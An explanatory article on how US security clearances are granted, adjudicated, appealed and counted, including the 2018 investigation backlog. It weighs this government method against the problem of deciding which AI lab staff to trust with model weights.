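# Security Clearance Vetting, Continuous Vetting and Their Use for AI Lab Staff

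## Security clearances: what they are and who grants them

A security clearance is a decision by the United States government that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. Before deciding, the government collects records on the person, talks to people who know them and weighs the findings against published criteria. It then keeps checking for as long as the person holds the clearance. Soldiers, civil servants and employees of private contractors all go through this process. More than four million people held a clearance at the last full count the government is known to have published.

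Governments use security clearances to decide whom to trust with information whose theft cannot be undone. A bank can replace stolen money, but a government cannot take back a secret that has reached a foreign intelligence service. Companies that build advanced AI systems now face a version of this problem with their own models, and an obvious option is to copy the government's method. Whether they should depends on how well that method works, which is harder to establish than one might expect for such a large, old system.

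### Levels, eligibility and access

Clearance levels reflect how much harm a leak could do. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be "serious", and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The Department of Energy, which maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, uses its own names, L and Q. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, pairs L with Secret and Q with Top Secret.

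"TS/SCI" means a Top Secret clearance with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), though people often mistake it for a fourth, higher level. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes SCI as a designation that admits holders of a Top Secret clearance to particular bodies of material. The government keeps that material in separate control systems, compartments and subcompartments, so two people with Top Secret clearances may have access to almost none of the same documents.

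A clearance does not by itself give someone access to classified information. Walsh and colleagues give three conditions for access: an adjudicator has found the person eligible, the sponsoring agency has granted the clearance, and the person has a need to know the specific information. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Security Clearance Process* makes the same distinction between eligibility and access. For example, a submarine reactor engineer with a Top Secret clearance has no need to know the names of informants in Moscow, so nobody should show them to her.

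Need to know deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it doesn't depend on predicting anyone's character and so still helps when investigators have misjudged someone. It limits what any one insider can take, where an insider is a person with authorised access who could misuse it, deliberately or carelessly. When a well-vetted organisation keeps its secrets, that may be partly because of compartments rather than vetting.

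The clearance process starts when a sponsor, either a federal agency or a contractor that works for one, needs a particular person cleared for a particular job. People cannot apply on their own. Usually the employer has already made the person a conditional offer.

The government decides separately whether to employ someone at all. For most civil service jobs, the hiring agency makes a "suitability" determination about the applicant's character and conduct. For contractors, military personnel and posts outside the ordinary hiring system, including intelligence roles, the equivalent is a "fitness" determination. The government also vets people in "public trust" positions. These jobs require no access to classified information, but a careless or dishonest person in one could do real damage to the government's work or to public confidence in it.

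Agencies judge suitability under a federal regulation (Part 731 of Title 5) and clearances under 13 adjudicative guidelines, which the next section covers. A person found suitable can still be denied a clearance and lose the job, since the job may require one.

### Who writes the rules, who investigates and who decides

Two officials set the rules. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, sets policy for clearances and sensitive national security positions as Security Executive Agent. The director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, sets policy for suitability and public trust.

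Since 2008 a body called the Performance Accountability Council has answered to the president for reforming the whole business, including Trusted Workforce 2.0, the overhaul that began in 2018. Four officials lead it. In mid-2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), they were:

- Eric Ueland of the Office of Management and Budget, who chairs it
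- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management
- Brad Hansell, the Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security

Hansell's seat reflects his department's role in background investigations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts about 95 per cent of federal background investigations, is part of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since 2025). GAO counts about two dozen other agencies that also conduct investigations, including the CIA, the FBI and the State Department.

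Investigators gather the facts and pass the file to an adjudicator, who decides whether to grant the clearance. The adjudicator is normally a trained official at the agency that is hiring or sponsoring the person. More than 100 departments and agencies take part in the clearance process, and most adjudicate their own employees' cases.

For employees of defence companies, by contrast, DCSA will usually both investigate and adjudicate, because it handles adjudications for "cleared industry" as well as for the Department of War. Overbaugh (2026) counts both as part of DCSA's workload in *An Update on DoD's Struggling Background Check System*, his testimony to a House committee as the agency's acting director.

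All clearance adjudicators apply the same guidelines, but their tolerance for risk varies. Walsh and colleagues warn applicants that one agency may accept an issue that another finds disqualifying. Some agencies also require a polygraph, or a medical or psychological examination. Agencies can honour each other's decisions, a practice called reciprocity, but GAO reported in 2024 that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had no reliable data on the extent to which they do. Anyone who proposes to copy "the government's method" would therefore have to specify which agency's practice they mean.

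### How many people hold clearances

The best count of people eligible for access to classified information is 4,243,937, as of 1 October 2019. It comes from ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), which drew on the government's three clearance databases, with duplicates removed. That count was still the latest available when the trade site ClearanceJobs published *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022).

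| 1 October 2019 | In access | Eligible, not in access | Total eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 1,251,958 | 132,102 | 1,384,060 |
| Secret or Confidential | 1,697,798 | 1,162,079 | 2,859,877 |
| All levels | 2,949,756 | 1,294,181 | 4,243,937 |

Almost a third of these people had no current access to classified information. ODNI explains that agencies clear people in advance because some positions, such as those supporting the military, might require immediate access at short notice. This is more common at the lower levels, where about 41 per cent of people with Secret or Confidential eligibility had no current access, compared with fewer than 10 per cent at Top Secret.

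Contractors accounted for just over a million of the eligible people, and 36 per cent of those at Top Secret. Vetting private employees is therefore routine, though other aspects of vetting AI company staff may be new.

According to Aftergood (2018), in *Tackling the Security Clearance Backlog*, the number of people with security clearances fell from 5.1 million to just over four million in the three years to the end of fiscal 2016. GAO's more recent figure of about 5.4 million, for October 2022, is not directly comparable because it includes people who are eligible for sensitive positions but do not necessarily have access to classified information.

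ClearanceJobs reports that the number of eligible people in the Department of War alone grew from roughly 4.6 million in fiscal 2021 to roughly 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026, while only 2.2 to 2.4 million had access to classified information throughout. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) attributes the department's rise to a surge in hiring. According to its notes, the series omits four intelligence agencies that the department oversees. It also includes people who have left but remain eligible, so some of the growth probably reflects how people are counted.

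These numbers are only rough. When GAO checked 28 statistics on the size of the cleared population at seven agencies for the spring of 2024, it found 14 inaccurate and 10 incomplete. ODNI's reporting form has two fields for the same headcount, and five of the seven agencies had entered different numbers in them. It is still safe to say that the cleared population is over four million. The number of people in access, a little under three million in 2019, is a better figure for judging the risk of theft, because people who are only eligible have no classified information to steal.

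The yearly flow of work is easier to pin down. Overbaugh told the committee that DCSA carried out about 2.6 million "investigation activities" in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. Some 1.6 million of these were Special Agreement Checks, quick verifications of a person's criminal history. The remaining million or so comprised 426,400 investigations at the Secret level, 423,300 for suitability, 142,800 at the Top Secret level and 7,600 that looked into a specific issue in a case. The Top Secret investigation is the one most people have in mind when they suggest clearing AI researchers, and it accounts for about one activity in 18. (Overbaugh's statement also has DCSA's vetting services supporting "more than 4 million Federal personnel". That is the number of people the agency serves, and its resemblance to the 2019 count of clearance holders is a coincidence.)

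### From loyalty boards to a common standard

The modern system grew out of the loyalty investigations of civilian federal employees that President Truman ordered in 1947. Boards in each agency could recommend dismissal if they saw reasonable grounds to believe an employee was disloyal, which in practice often meant ties to communist organisations. In 1953 President Eisenhower replaced the programme with Executive Order 10450, which made the head of each agency responsible for applying a broader test of whether a person's employment was clearly consistent with national security. Agencies now had to consider dishonesty, heavy drinking, drug addiction and what the order termed "sexual perversion" as well as loyalty. They used the "sexual perversion" ground to force out gay and lesbian employees, thousands of them by historians' estimates.

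Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in August 1995, set uniform rules for access to classified information across the executive branch. The FBI had arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, the year before, and the order gave investigators more power to examine the finances of people with access. It also barred discrimination on the basis of sexual orientation and gave people who were refused a clearance a written explanation and a chance to appeal. It kept the rule that adjudicators must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security and against the applicant. Some trustworthy people will be refused as a result, and the 1950s showed that officials can be confident but wrong about which traits signal danger.

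### Model weights, and what vetting is supposed to achieve

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. Even weights that took an enormous amount of computing to produce can be copied about as easily as any other large file, and the developer has no way to recall a copy. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware and software can run the model and train it further, including to remove any safeguards the developer built in.

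Model weights resemble a classified document more than a password, because their owner cannot make a stolen copy useless by changing them. Security engineering can reduce the number of people able to take the weights, but some researchers and engineers need to work with them or with the machines that hold them. The company must therefore decide whom to trust with access, and the clearance system is the largest existing attempt to make such decisions. But weights are not classified merely because they are valuable or dangerous, so an AI lab with no government work has no sponsor and no obvious way into the system.

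Supporters of vetting can mean different things when they say that it works. The most familiar claim is that it keeps out bad risks. This is true only if people who will later betray a trust already differ from everyone else when they apply, and if an investigator can find that difference in records and interviews. There is less public data on this claim than on the others. In the released copy of its 2019 report, ODNI withheld even the percentage of intelligence agency cases that ended in denial or revocation.

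Vetting might instead catch people who change after they are hired. Someone who was trustworthy at 25 may be bankrupt, embittered or under pressure from a foreign intelligence service at 40, and even a perfect investigation at hiring would have found nothing wrong. The government has put much of its recent effort into detecting such changes. This works only if the change leaves a trace somewhere the government looks, and someone acts on it before the damage is done.

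Vetting may also deter people who expect scrutiny from stealing anything, or from applying for the job at all. This could be its most valuable effect, but it would be very hard to observe, since a theft that nobody attempts leaves no record. The official definition of personnel vetting that Walsh and colleagues quote covers trust at hiring and throughout a person's service, but doesn't mention deterrence.

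A programme could do well on one of these and badly on the others, so each needs its own evidence. The government has collected little useful evidence. ODNI's stated goal is to "establish and maintain a trusted workforce", which GAO judged too broad to compare results against. ODNI officials told GAO that, apart from timeliness, they do not use the data they collect to assess progress towards their goals.

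## How a person is investigated and judged

Suppose a defence contractor wants to hire an engineer for work that requires a Top Secret clearance. The company makes her a conditional offer, sponsors her for the clearance and tells her to fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), the government's questionnaire for national security positions. The rest of the process, which takes months, depends heavily on her answers.

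### The questionnaire and the first checks

The SF-86 is more than a hundred pages long when printed. The engineer has to list where she has lived, worked and studied over the past ten years, and name people who can confirm it. She has to identify her close relatives and their citizenship, any foreigners she is close to, and her recent travel abroad. Other sections cover arrests, illegal drugs, alcohol, certain mental health conditions and debts more than 120 days overdue. The government is replacing the form with the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. But according to *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026), contractors' updates are still due five years after their last SF-86.

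Much of the investigation consists of checking these answers, so it relies on applicants to disclose things that could count against them. An applicant who admits to an embarrassing episode may have to explain it, but hiding it is riskier because adjudicators treat the concealment as a separate problem, and often as the worse one. Deliberately lying on the form is also a federal crime.

She may also have to give fingerprints, which investigators use to confirm her identity and search criminal records. Walsh and colleagues warn that if the job requires fingerprints, the background investigation cannot begin until the government has received and processed them.

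The sponsoring agency then reviews the form and quickly checks her credit, identity, citizenship and any federal law enforcement records. If these checks raise no concerns, it may make a preliminary determination, which lets her start work or gives her an interim clearance while the investigation continues. Under ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, an agency can do this once investigators report that the "high-yield" record checks are complete, but it must wait for the full investigation before making a final decision.

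Not every agency grants interim clearances, and an agency that does can withdraw one at any time. Failing to get one doesn't count against the applicant later. Interim clearances save months of idle time, but they are based on a form and some database searches, so a person with clean records could be reading classified information before an investigator has spoken to anyone who knows her.

### Records and interviews

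In the full investigation, an investigator compares the applicant's answers with records and follows up on anything that doesn't match. The level of clearance determines how much further the investigation goes.

For a Secret clearance, investigators work mostly from records, such as criminal histories, credit reports and checks with police forces and past employers. They normally interview the applicant only if something needs explaining. For a Top Secret clearance, an investigator interviews the applicant as a matter of routine, then talks to her employers, colleagues, neighbours and friends, and often to a former spouse. Some of these will be people she didn't name, whom the investigator found by asking the others. (The new three-tier model of investigations regroups the levels but keeps this difference in depth.)

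Interviews can reveal things that no database holds, such as a grudge against an employer or a drinking problem that has never led to an arrest. But they depend on the candour of people who may like the applicant and want her to get the job. Two thirds of the people eligible for access in 2019 were at Secret or below, so many clearance holders have probably never been interviewed by an investigator.

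The engineer's own interview may take place in person, by phone or by video. The investigator goes through the questionnaire with her and asks about gaps and discrepancies. If her credit report shows an unpaid debt, she will first have to explain it in this interview. The investigator then compiles the findings and sends the file to an adjudicator. Software can approve some of the cleanest files, but a human adjudicator has to read a file that shows debts and a foreign parent.

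### The 13 guidelines

The adjudicator's criteria come from ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, which took effect in June 2017. They are usually called SEAD 4, short for Security Executive Agent Directive 4.

| Guideline | Concern behind it | Example of what can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| A: Allegiance to the United States | A person who supports acts against the country may be unwilling to protect its secrets | Advocating sabotage, espionage or terrorism |
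| B: Foreign influence | Ties abroad may divide a person's loyalties or give someone a means of pressure | A relative abroad whose situation raises the risk of coercion |
| C: Foreign preference | A person who favours another country may help it at the expense of the United States | Failing to report a foreign passport |
| D: Sexual behaviour | Criminal or reckless behaviour may show poor judgement or invite blackmail | Behaviour that leaves the person open to coercion |
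| E: Personal conduct | Dishonesty and rule-breaking cast doubt on reliability, especially during vetting itself | Deliberately omitting facts from the questionnaire |
| F: Financial considerations | Unpaid debts may show poor self-control, and financial strain can tempt people into crime | Inability or unwillingness to pay debts, or unexplained wealth |
| G: Alcohol consumption | Heavy drinking often leads to poor judgement | Driving while drunk |
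| H: Drug involvement and substance misuse | Drugs can impair people, and illegal use suggests an unwillingness to follow rules | Any illegal drug use while holding access |
| I: Psychological conditions | Some conditions can impair judgement or reliability | A qualified professional's opinion that a condition may do so |
| J: Criminal conduct | Crime calls into question a person's willingness to obey the law | Credible evidence of a crime, even without a charge |
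| K: Handling protected information | Past mishandling casts doubt on a person's ability to safeguard information | Keeping protected material in an unauthorised place |
| L: Outside activities | Other work may conflict with security duties | Working for a foreign government, paid or unpaid |
| M: Use of information technology | Misuse of computer systems suggests a person may not protect them | Entering a system without authorisation |

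Only Guidelines K and M deal mainly with how a person treats information and the systems that hold it. Most of the others treat behaviour elsewhere in life as a sign of disloyalty, poor self-control or exposure to pressure. Guideline K also covers a company's proprietary information, so someone who took a former employer's trade secrets home could fail on it even if they had never seen a classified document.

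Under ODNI's rules, adjudicators may not hold mental health counselling alone against anyone, and dual citizenship is not disqualifying without a conflict with American interests or an attempt to conceal it.

The one absolute bar comes from a 2008 law known as the Bond Amendment, which forbids agencies to grant or renew a clearance for anyone who currently uses illegal drugs or is an addict. The law also restricts access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, special access programmes (which put extra controls on particular secret projects) and nuclear weapons data. Unless it grants a waiver, an agency cannot give that access to anyone who was sentenced to more than a year in prison and served at least a year of it, has a dishonourable discharge or is legally incompetent.

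### Weighing the file

Under each guideline, ODNI lists conditions that "may be disqualifying" and others that could mitigate the concern. A disqualifying condition does not lead to automatic refusal, because the adjudicator then looks for mitigating facts, such as that the conduct happened long ago, the person got treatment, or somebody else caused the problem.

The adjudicator is supposed to weigh all of this together, favourable and unfavourable, to decide whether the applicant is "an acceptable security risk". ODNI calls this the whole-person concept and lists nine factors for judging conduct, including how serious and recent it was, how old the person was, why they did it, whether they have changed and how likely they are to do it again.

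ODNI describes the decision as an "overall common sense judgment", which leaves the adjudicator a great deal of discretion. There is no points system or passing score. One serious problem can be enough for a denial, and so can several small ones that form a pattern.

ODNI kept the rule from the 1995 executive order that any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. Unlike a criminal defendant, the engineer must satisfy the adjudicator that clearing her is "clearly consistent" with the country's interests. The government can deny her clearance without showing even that she would probably betray secrets.

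The adjudicator also has options between granting a clearance outright and denying it. For a minor problem, an agency can grant the clearance with a warning that the person may lose their eligibility if it happens again. For a more serious one, it can grant the clearance on conditions, such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements. It can also waive a substantial problem when the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the concern. Some people with clearances therefore have known risks on file that an agency chose to accept.

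### One engineer, different facts

If the engineer owes $40,000 in overdue debt and her mother lives abroad, the financial and foreign-influence guidelines apply, but these facts don't settle the case.

In a favourable version, the engineer's husband needed emergency surgery shortly before she lost her previous job, and the couple fell behind on medical bills and credit cards. She called the creditors within weeks, saw a non-profit credit counsellor and agreed on a repayment plan. Her bank statements show 14 months of payments. She listed every debt on her SF-86. Her mother is a retired teacher in Portugal who has never worked for the government there and doesn't depend on her daughter for money. The engineer phones her mother every week, but her own home, husband and children are in Virginia.

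The debt still raises a concern under Guideline F, because she was unable to pay and has a history of missed payments. But three mitigating conditions help her. The first applies because the causes were largely beyond her control and she acted responsibly, both of which it requires. The second applies because counselling has helped bring the problem under control, and the third because she is keeping to a good-faith plan to repay.

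A foreign relative, such as the engineer's mother, raises a concern only if the contact creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or exploitation, and nothing in this case suggests that it does. If the adjudicator disagreed, the engineer could point to her mother's circumstances and her own deep ties to the United States. She couldn't use the mitigating condition for casual and infrequent contact, because she calls her mother every week. She would probably get the clearance.

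In a second version of the case, the engineer owes the same amount and still has a parent abroad, but everything else is different. She ran up the debt at casinos, could have paid some of it and ignored the creditors' letters. She left two accounts off the form and admitted to them only after the investigator showed her the credit report. Her mother works for a ministry in a country known to target Americans for their secrets. The engineer sends her mother money each month and owns half of a valuable flat there, but reported neither the payments nor the flat.

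Guideline F now covers her debt, her refusal to pay it and her gambling, and none of the mitigating conditions fits. Guideline B applies because her mother's employer could put pressure on her, she has a substantial property interest and she failed to disclose foreign ties. Guideline E also applies because she left accounts off the form. Correcting an omission can mitigate it, but only if the applicant does so before anyone confronts her. The problems also make each other worse, since a foreign official could offer to clear her debts or threaten her mother's job. She would almost certainly be refused a clearance.

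Many real cases fall between these two. Suppose she lost her job, told the truth throughout and began repaying the debt six weeks ago, but her retired mother lives in that same hostile country. One adjudicator might grant a clearance on condition that she submits regular financial statements, and another might conclude that six weeks is too short to prove anything. The rule on doubt favours refusal. A later section covers research on how often adjudicators agree.

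She may be as trustworthy in this version as in the first, but she has less evidence of it. Jones's *DOHA Hearings*, a guide on the job board ClearedJobs.Net, cites an Appeal Board decision that judges may reasonably expect an applicant to document that she is resolving her debts. The applicant in that case won on three of six financial allegations but still lost. This puts an honest person who keeps poor records at a disadvantage to a careful spy with a good credit score, who has no financial problems to explain.

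### Denial and the hearing

A contractor's employee can challenge a refusal before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), part of the Pentagon's legal service. The main rules are in a Department of Defense directive, *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), which the department later updated with the current guidelines.

The engineer first receives a statement of reasons, which must list the government's concerns in as much detail as national security permits. She has 20 days to answer under oath, and must admit or deny each allegation. If she wants a hearing, she has to ask for it in that answer. Otherwise a judge will normally decide the case from the written record. If she doesn't answer, the office can drop her application and have any existing clearance revoked.

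At the hearing, a government lawyer presents evidence for whatever facts the applicant disputes. The applicant can bring a lawyer at her own expense, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's. The government can't use the investigator's report as evidence unless a witness authenticates it. But the judge can't subpoena anyone, as Jones points out, so a supervisor who would support the applicant can decline to testify.

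The standard of proof also favours the government. Jones quotes a January 2026 decision in which the judge required "more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance" of evidence. A judge can therefore accept a disputed allegation without finding it more likely true than false. The engineer must then rebut or mitigate it, and she has the final burden of persuading the judge that she should have a clearance.

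DOHA's judges are Pentagon attorneys appointed by the department's General Counsel. The directive requires the General Counsel to ensure that they are independent enough to be fair, but they lack the protected tenure of federal court judges.

If she loses the hearing, she has 15 days to appeal to a three-member Appeal Board. The board accepts no new evidence and looks only for errors in the judge's findings, procedure or reasoning, so the hearing is usually her last chance to present evidence. After a final denial, she cannot reapply until a year after the first unfavourable decision, and then only through an employer. If she eventually wins, she can recover lost earnings only if she proves that the department was grossly negligent, and she cannot recover her legal fees.

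This process can take months. In the January 2026 case of a software engineer, 266 days passed between the statement of reasons and the denial. A government shutdown that sent every DOHA judge home accounted for 43 of those days. Jones warns that this is only one case and that DOHA publishes no average. Most private employers would struggle to hold a post open for that long, so a candidate could lose the job even if she won her case.

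Civil servants and military personnel go through a different process, which has changed twice in two years. ClearanceJobs' *DoD Makes Significant Changes to Security Clearance Due Process Procedures* (2025) reports that in December 2024 DCSA took over a substantial share of the hearings that DOHA had traditionally handled. But Executive Order 12968 entitles people to appear before an authority "other than the investigating entity", and DCSA is the government's main investigator.

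In May 2026 a Justice Department official, T. Elliot Gaiser, concluded that DCSA could not lawfully hold these hearings. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's General Counsel ended the programme and voided the decisions DCSA had based on its own hearings. DOHA must now review those cases, including those the employee won. The General Counsel also found practical problems, including with access to evidence and the right to counsel.

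People who work on the most closely guarded secrets may have the least procedural protection. DOHA's process for contractors covers Confidential, Secret and Top Secret eligibility, but not access to compartmented information or special access programmes. In January 2026 the Air Force ended both in-person and online hearings for special access appeals. The Air Force office that oversees the programmes now makes the final decision from the written record, according to Federal News Network's *Air Force ends hearings for SAP appeals, raising due process questions* (2026).

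### What the courts will review

An applicant whose appeal within the government fails is unlikely to win in court, mainly because of a 1988 case about Thomas Egan. The Navy refused Egan a clearance, largely because of his criminal record, and he lost his job as a labourer at a Trident submarine base in Washington state.

Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to dismissal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance. The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a "predictive judgment" about how someone will behave, and belongs with officials who have experience of protecting classified information. It added that such decisions should "err, if they must, on the side of denials".

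*Egan* concerned one board and one statute, but government lawyers soon applied it more broadly. In a brief from the same year, the Justice Department (1988) argued that *Egan* defeated a claim against the Air Force in which a lower court had seen a possible violation of equal protection. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argues that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended, that the Court strayed into the question of presidential power, and that officials have since cited the decision to claim authority it did not settle.

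Courts are still working out how far *Egan* limits their review of clearance decisions. In April 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a former Homeland Security employee's claim that officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for earlier discrimination complaints. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) notes that the judges treated *Egan* as a "nonjurisdictional limit", which roughly means that it restricts what a court may review but does not remove the court's power to hear the case.

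Another judge went much further and ordered the government to restore the clearance of Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer. The Justice Department asked an appeals court to reverse that order, arguing that clearance decisions belong to the executive branch, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026). Few applicants can count on a ruling like Zaid's, and for most the government's internal decision will be final.

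### How often people are refused, and why

Published denial rates are scarce and old. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015) gives figures from ODNI's report for 2014. The National Security Agency had the highest denial rate, at 9.2 per cent, and the FBI the lowest, at 0.1 per cent. The CIA's denial rate was 6.5 per cent and its revocation rate was 0.6 per cent.

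Applicants to the National Security Agency are unlikely to have been 90 times as risky as applicants to the FBI. ODNI cautioned that agencies report denials differently. An agency that turns people away at the suitability stage, or lets them withdraw before a decision, will record few denials even if it rejects many applicants. More recent figures might not resolve this either, since GAO found more than 60 per cent of the clearance data it reviewed unreliable.

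The reasons for refusal are no better documented. Debt comes up more often than any other issue in DOHA's published decisions, which fits the long list of financial conditions in the guidelines. But, as Jones notes, DOHA produces no written decision when a case closes before reaching a judge, and the mix of issues could be quite different among people who gave up or quickly resolved the concerns about them.

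People lose or fail to get clearances over psychological conditions much less often than many fear. Winkie (2023), in *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows*, reported from Pentagon data that the rate among troops is low, and far lower than for other grounds. The fear may be a security problem if it keeps people from getting treatment.

Psychological conditions alone can still lead to a denial, as in one case in the Energy Department's *Summary of Decisions* (2026) for one week in May. Two months earlier, another judge at the department had granted a clearance in a case where psychological conditions were also the only issue.

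### What the guidelines are based on

The guidelines amount to predictions about behaviour, but SEAD 4 cites no research to support them. The authorities listed at the start of the directive are laws, executive orders and a government memorandum. ODNI states as fact that heavy drinking often leads to poor judgement and that people with too much debt are at greater risk of having to commit crimes for money. It is more cautious about lying during vetting, which it says "may be predictive" of a person's willingness or ability to protect national security.

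The guidelines date from 1997, as the Energy Department noted when it adopted the current version, and the government revised them in 2005. ODNI later began a formal review. According to ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Criteria Released* (2017), officials spent eight years studying the guidelines and consulting other agencies about proposed changes. That suggests a careful effort to agree on common rules, which is different from testing whether people with large debts or relatives abroad are more likely to betray secrets, and by how much.

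Many of the guidelines are plausible, and some reflect experience with spies who sold secrets for money. Deciding how much weight to give each factor is the harder problem, because adjudicators have no published estimate of how much $40,000 of debt raises the risk of betrayal, or how much 14 months of repayments reduces it. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court deferred to the government's expertise in making such predictions without asking for evidence that they were accurate.

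## The 2018 backlog: how it grew and how it was cleared

Vetting can also fail by being slow, and by 2018 it was very slow. In April 2018, 725,000 investigations were pending at the National Background Investigations Bureau, the part of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) that did most federal investigations before DCSA took over. About 190,000 had been pending in August 2014.

Administrative records document the backlog's growth and decline in some detail, including how long people waited and roughly why. They can't show whether investigators reached the right conclusions.

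### What was in the queue

Many of the 725,000 pieces of work in the backlog had nothing to do with clearances. Phalen (2018), the bureau's director, gave the Senate Intelligence Committee a breakdown in March, when the total was about 710,000. About 340,000 were initial investigations for a clearance, and 206,000 were periodic reinvestigations of people who already held one. The other 164,000 were either simple record checks or investigations for suitability and credentials.

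Not all of the pending cases were backlog, since an agency that keeps receiving cases will always have some in progress. The bureau considered about 180,000 cases, or roughly six weeks of work, a "healthy" inventory. By that standard, the backlog was about 545,000 cases at its peak.

### How the queue grew

The trouble began with a contractor, US Investigations Services (USIS). It was the largest of three companies that OPM hired in 2011 to do investigative fieldwork, and GAO reported in a December 2017 audit that it had about 65 per cent of the contractors' workload. Contractors carried out about 60 per cent of all the bureau's investigations in 2017. If their share was similar in 2014, USIS was doing about two in every five investigations.

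The contract required USIS to review the quality of every file before sending it to OPM. In October 2013 the Justice Department announced that the government would join a former USIS employee's fraud suit against the company. The government alleged that USIS had skipped these reviews to increase its revenue and profits. USIS also held a separate OPM contract to do the final reviews of cases before they went to the agencies that had requested them.

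OPM decided in September 2014 not to renew USIS's fieldwork contract. USIS and its parent company settled the suit for $30 million in August 2015, without any finding of liability. OPM looked back at the cases and found that the unreviewed ones were generally simpler and that its own reviewers had sent fewer of them back. The missing reviews may therefore have done less damage than the sudden loss of USIS's investigators.

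Replacing those investigators took years. New recruits learn from experienced investigators, who have less time for their own cases while they teach. By July 2017 the bureau had filled 1,620 of its 1,975 authorised posts for federal investigators, and so many people were leaving that it planned on 277 vacancies at any time. OPM had also responded to the USIS affair by having federal employees review every report from a contractor. Previously, federal employees or a support contractor had reviewed only some of these reports. About 350 people were reviewing them by 2017. The share of contractors' cases that needed rework fell from about 6 per cent to 3.2 per cent in two years.

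The second setback came in 2015, when OPM discovered that intruders had compromised its background investigation files on 21.5 million people. (Czyz (2026), a GAO director, puts the number at over 22 million in *Personnel Vetting*, her testimony to Congress.) Whoever took the files could learn the weaknesses of people the government trusted. Any organisation that vets its staff this thoroughly creates files that are a similar target.

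After the breach, OPM reviewed the security of its computers and temporarily suspended the website where applicants submitted their forms. The breach also led the government to create the new investigations bureau, which opened in October 2016, and to have the Pentagon build a replacement computer system, NBIS.

The contractor probably explains more of the backlog than the breach does. The House Oversight Committee's *Security Clearance Reform* puts the backlog at 388,000 new investigations and 117,000 reinvestigations at the end of September 2015. If the committee and GAO were counting the same things, almost 60 per cent of the rise to the 2018 peak happened in the first 13 months after August 2014. The breach had not yet caused any disruption for most of that period.

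Rising demand is a less straightforward cause. The number of people with clearances was falling for much of this time, so a growing cleared workforce can't explain the backlog. But standards approved in 2012 required more work from investigators and changed how often some clearance holders had to be reinvestigated. New cases were also increasing by late 2018, after the queue had begun to shrink. For most of the period, the bureau had too few investigators for its workload. Between October 2016 and July 2017, its inventory was still growing by about 3,600 cases a week.

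### What the wait cost

Miller (2018), a former deputy director of the bureau, reports in *2018 State of the Security Clearance Process* that investigations at the worst point averaged 323 days for Top Secret and 132 for Secret, up from earlier averages of 77 and 28 days. Senator Mark Warner later recalled an average of "about two years" for Top Secret, in a 2024 hearing published as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Personnel Vetting, Security Clearance Reform, and Trusted Workforce 2.0* (2026). Miller's figure excludes adjudication, which adds time, but probably only the unluckiest applicants waited two years, and the average was shorter.

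Official statistics from the time look better, partly because they left out the slowest 10 per cent of cases. A 2004 law set a goal of 40 days for the fastest 90 per cent of investigations, and in 2012 ODNI set a longer goal for Top Secret investigations. In fiscal 2012, 78 per cent of the agencies GAO examined met the Top Secret goal in at least three of the four quarters. By 2016 only 12 per cent did, and only 2 per cent met the goal for Secret investigations that often.

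In January 2018 GAO added the government-wide clearance process to its High-Risk List of federal programmes in serious need of reform, citing delays and a lack of measures of quality (GAO 2018). It had put the Pentagon's clearance programme on the list in 2005.

GAO warned at the time of harms that the statistics don't measure. Good candidates take other jobs while they wait. Contractors staff projects with people who already have clearances, who may not be the best people for the work. Delayed reinvestigations are also a security risk, because people keep their access while nobody re-examines them.

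The backlog also weakened the checks on new people. In November 2018, about 112,000 people, roughly 40 per cent of those waiting for an initial Secret or Top Secret investigation, already had interim clearances. Agencies had let them start early because the posts would otherwise have stayed empty.

### How the queue shrank

GAO was pessimistic in 2017 because the bureau had told it that even the more promising of its staffing scenarios would not bring the inventory down to a healthy level before fiscal 2022. But the inventory fell 41 per cent in 14 months, to 424,000 by June 2019, and Phalen credited technology and extra investigators, according to ExecutiveGov's *Charlie Phalen* (2019).

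The increase in investigators is the best-documented part of how the backlog was cleared. In December 2018, Phalen told a House subcommittee that the bureau had nearly 8,800 federal and contract investigators, 51 per cent more than in October 2016 (*Statement of Charles S. Phalen, Jr*, 2018). Field capacity was now higher than in 2014, but it had taken about four years to make up for the loss of USIS.

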